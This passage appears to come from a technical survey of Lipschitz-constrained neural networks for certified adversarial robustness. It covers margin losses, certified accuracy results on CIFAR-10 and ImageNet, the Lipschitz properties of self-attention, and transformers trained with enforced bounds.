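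Cross-entropy has no such cut-off, but two settings let us control it. We can subtract an offset m from the correct class's score, which forces the network to win by more, and divide all scores by a temperature t. With two classes, and after multiplying by t to keep the scale comparable, the loss is

t · log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

The temperature t determines how much each example influences training. With m = 0 and t = 1, the loss falls by 0.45 per unit of margin for a correctly classified example with M = 0.2, and by 0.55 for a misclassified one with M = −0.2. Enlarging an existing certificate therefore reduces the loss almost as fast as correcting an error. At t = 0.05 the rates are 0.018 and 0.982, so training concentrates on the misclassified examples.

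Béthune, Boissin and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), where τ is 1/t. As the temperature rises, the best 1-Lipschitz function approaches the one with the largest average margin, where errors count as negative margins. They prove that this function can misclassify nearly half of all inputs even when the classes don't overlap. A user can choose a point between the two extremes by adjusting the temperature, or by using a loss from earlier work that adds a hinge loss to the negative margin and adjusting the hinge loss's weight.

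Other losses encourage large margins in different ways. GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. This class scores below the predicted class exactly when the prediction has a certified radius of more than ε, so ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes rewards certified predictions. EMMA, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, penalises the worst changes towards several rival classes at once. BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025 that uses Fourier transforms, is trained with a loss that puts less emphasis on examples whose margins are already large.

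### Certified accuracy

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 from Hu and colleagues, who trained LipNeXt with the EMMA loss. The certified column is for a Euclidean radius of 36/255. LiResNet and EMMA come from the same work, and a diffusion model produced the generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
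| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 68.6% at a radius of 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. These guarantees are useful only against a tightly limited attacker. The smallest radius, 36/255, doesn't cover changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one step on an 8-bit scale.

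Without generated training images, increasing model size has mixed effects. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 by two points but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. More data helps, but each further gain requires much more of it. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

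On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | not given | not given |
| BRONet, 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | not given | not given |
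| LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The reported 3% gain at the smaller radius comes from comparing networks trained without generated images. Against BRONet trained with generated images, LipNeXt leads by half a point and has over twenty times as many parameters. At radius 1, randomised smoothing had already reached 37% in 2019, but its certificates rely on slow random sampling, while LipNeXt's need only one evaluation of the network.

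Adversarially trained networks have no certified accuracy to compare, and studies usually attack them at a different radius. Chiron and colleagues compared adversarially trained and 1-Lipschitz-style networks directly by running the same attack of size 0.5 on both. All the networks are versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
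|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 0.28% | none |
| Adversarial | 86.99% | 61.88% | none |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.59% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

Adversarial training had the highest accuracy under attack, by almost nine points, and higher clean accuracy than the most robust constrained network. However, its 61.88% accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

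### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

Béthune and colleagues argue that a strict constraint need not lower accuracy, although the table seems to show that it does. If g is any classifier with Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions, so 1-Lipschitz functions can be just as accurate. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy, to show that training can find complicated 1-Lipschitz functions. They attribute the low accuracy in earlier work partly to leaving the temperature at 1. With better settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

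In this view, each value in the L column sets a temperature. A network with constant L is L times a 1-Lipschitz network, and multiplying the scores by L has the same effect on cross-entropy as dividing the temperature by L. The network with L = 1 has a stricter constraint than the one with L = 4 but lower certified accuracy, because the loss at L = 1 leaves too many images misclassified.

The rescaling argument shows that bounding the gradient need not reduce accuracy, but not that accuracy and large certificates are compatible, since dividing by L also divides the margins. To show that they are, Béthune and colleagues use the signed distance function, whose absolute value is the distance to the nearest change of class and whose sign is the prediction. It is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificates are exact. In the running example, it would make the same predictions as f and certify the full distance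 of 0.099 at x, while f/101.02 certifies only half of that. If inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, some 1-Lipschitz function classifies all of them correctly with a certificate of at least ε.

So the constraint allows high accuracy on well-separated classes, but networks still have to learn from limited data a function that achieves it. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt nearly matches the clean accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-18 above, with the help of generated images and many more parameters. On ImageNet, its accuracy is 57.0%, far below the 84.19% of the normally trained Swin transformer and the 77.20% of the adversarially trained one in the comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

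LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, sets L automatically. Its goal is calibration, meaning that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are correct. After every epoch, LiST finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images and replaces L with L/T. This tightens the constraint when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it when the network is underconfident. Starting values of L between 0.01 and 10 all led to final values within a range of 3%, at about 35 on CIFAR-10.

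Rescaling a trained network can't replace this procedure, because it leaves every certificate unchanged. It also gives the wrong value of L. The best rescaling factor for the network trained with L = 1 was about 1.85, but networks with L set before training were best calibrated with L near 32.

Calibration is a reasonable way to choose among settings, but it isn't designed to produce large certificates. With no offset, LiST certified 34.52% of the images, far fewer than the fixed setting L = 4. (Elsewhere the paper gives 25.8% for apparently the same setting.) With an offset of 3, LiST certified slightly more images than L = 4, at slightly lower clean accuracy, and remained well calibrated. The user then has to choose the offset.

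### Why attention has no global constant

The constructions above all rely on layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, and standard attention has none. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this by examining a token equal to zero. In the simplest case each token is a single number, and the output for token x_i is a weighted average of all tokens x_j, with weights proportional to exp(a · x_i · x_j). If x_i = 0, all the weights are equal, and the derivative of the output with respect to x_i is

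a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N,

where N is the number of tokens. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with a = 1, the variance is 66.7 and the derivative is 67. For 0, 100 and −100, it is about 6,667. A slight increase in the first token shifts nearly all the weight to the largest token, and the shift is more abrupt the further apart the tokens are.

If tokens stay within a ball of fixed radius, self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that this constant grows at most in proportion to √N, where N is the sequence length. The worst case grows about that fast over some range of sequence lengths, but self-attention is much less sensitive to changes in a sequence of identical tokens.

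Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which computes the weights from the squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product, so distant tokens receive almost no weight. For the tokens 0, s and −s, with weights proportional to exp(−(x_i − x_j)²), the weighted variance never exceeds about 0.46, however large s is. The queries and keys must use the same weight matrix, because otherwise L2 attention has no global Lipschitz constant either.

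The proved bound is still too large for certificates. It grows like √N · log N. For an image transformer with N = 196 patches and a single head of width 64, it is about 24 per layer even if every weight matrix has norm 1. The product over twelve layers exceeds 10¹⁶.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed a layer with a constant of 1 in a more limited sense. Given other tokens y_j, it changes x to

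x − η Σ_j w_j A y_j, with weights w_j proportional to exp(xᵀA y_j).

The sum is the gradient of a convex function, and its derivative with respect to x is the weighted covariance matrix of the vectors Ay_j. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and the largest ‖Ay_j‖². If η is at most 2 divided by that maximum, the layer's Jacobian has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, by the same argument as for the ReLU layer with a skip connection. But this bound only covers changes to x while the other tokens stay fixed, and an attacker who alters an image usually changes all the tokens. Furuya and colleagues prove only that some finite constant exists for changes to the other tokens, and that constant depends on the depth and the size of the input region.

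### Transformers with enforced bounds

For images, the most successful approach has been to remove attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces it with a parameter-free shift, as LipNeXt does. For language, *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) keeps attention but makes its linear operations orthogonal and bounds the remaining steps. It reports better certificates than earlier methods for transformers. Brau and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

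Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much worse a language model performs when its Lipschitz constant is kept small. They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step and changed two parts of the architecture. An ordinary skip connection, x + block(x), can double the bound at each layer even if the block is 1-Lipschitz. They used a weighted average of x and block(x) instead, which keeps the bound at 1. They also divided the products of queries and keys by the vectors' dimension d instead of its square root, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz for tokens whose entries have a root-mean-square size of at most 1.

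To compute the bound, they first limit how large the values in each layer can become, since the sensitivity of attention depends on this. They then work through the layers and update the constant at each one. These are the results for models with 145 million parameters, which predict the next token of internet text:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | 39.4% |
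| Weight norms at most 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms at most 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification, because dividing a margin of 10 by it gives a radius far below the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can represent. The true constant may be much smaller. Newhouse and colleagues note that the model's largest activation was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, although small activations can still change quickly as the input changes.

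Small models did better. A transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, two dense networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 both had a clean accuracy of about 45%, which is low by current standards, but the one with the lower bound withstood attacks better.

Even with a small gradient bound, text is difficult because an attacker who replaces characters or words can move the network's input a long way in Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that instead bounds how much each layer's output changes under insertions, deletions and substitutions, so the certified radius is a number of edits.
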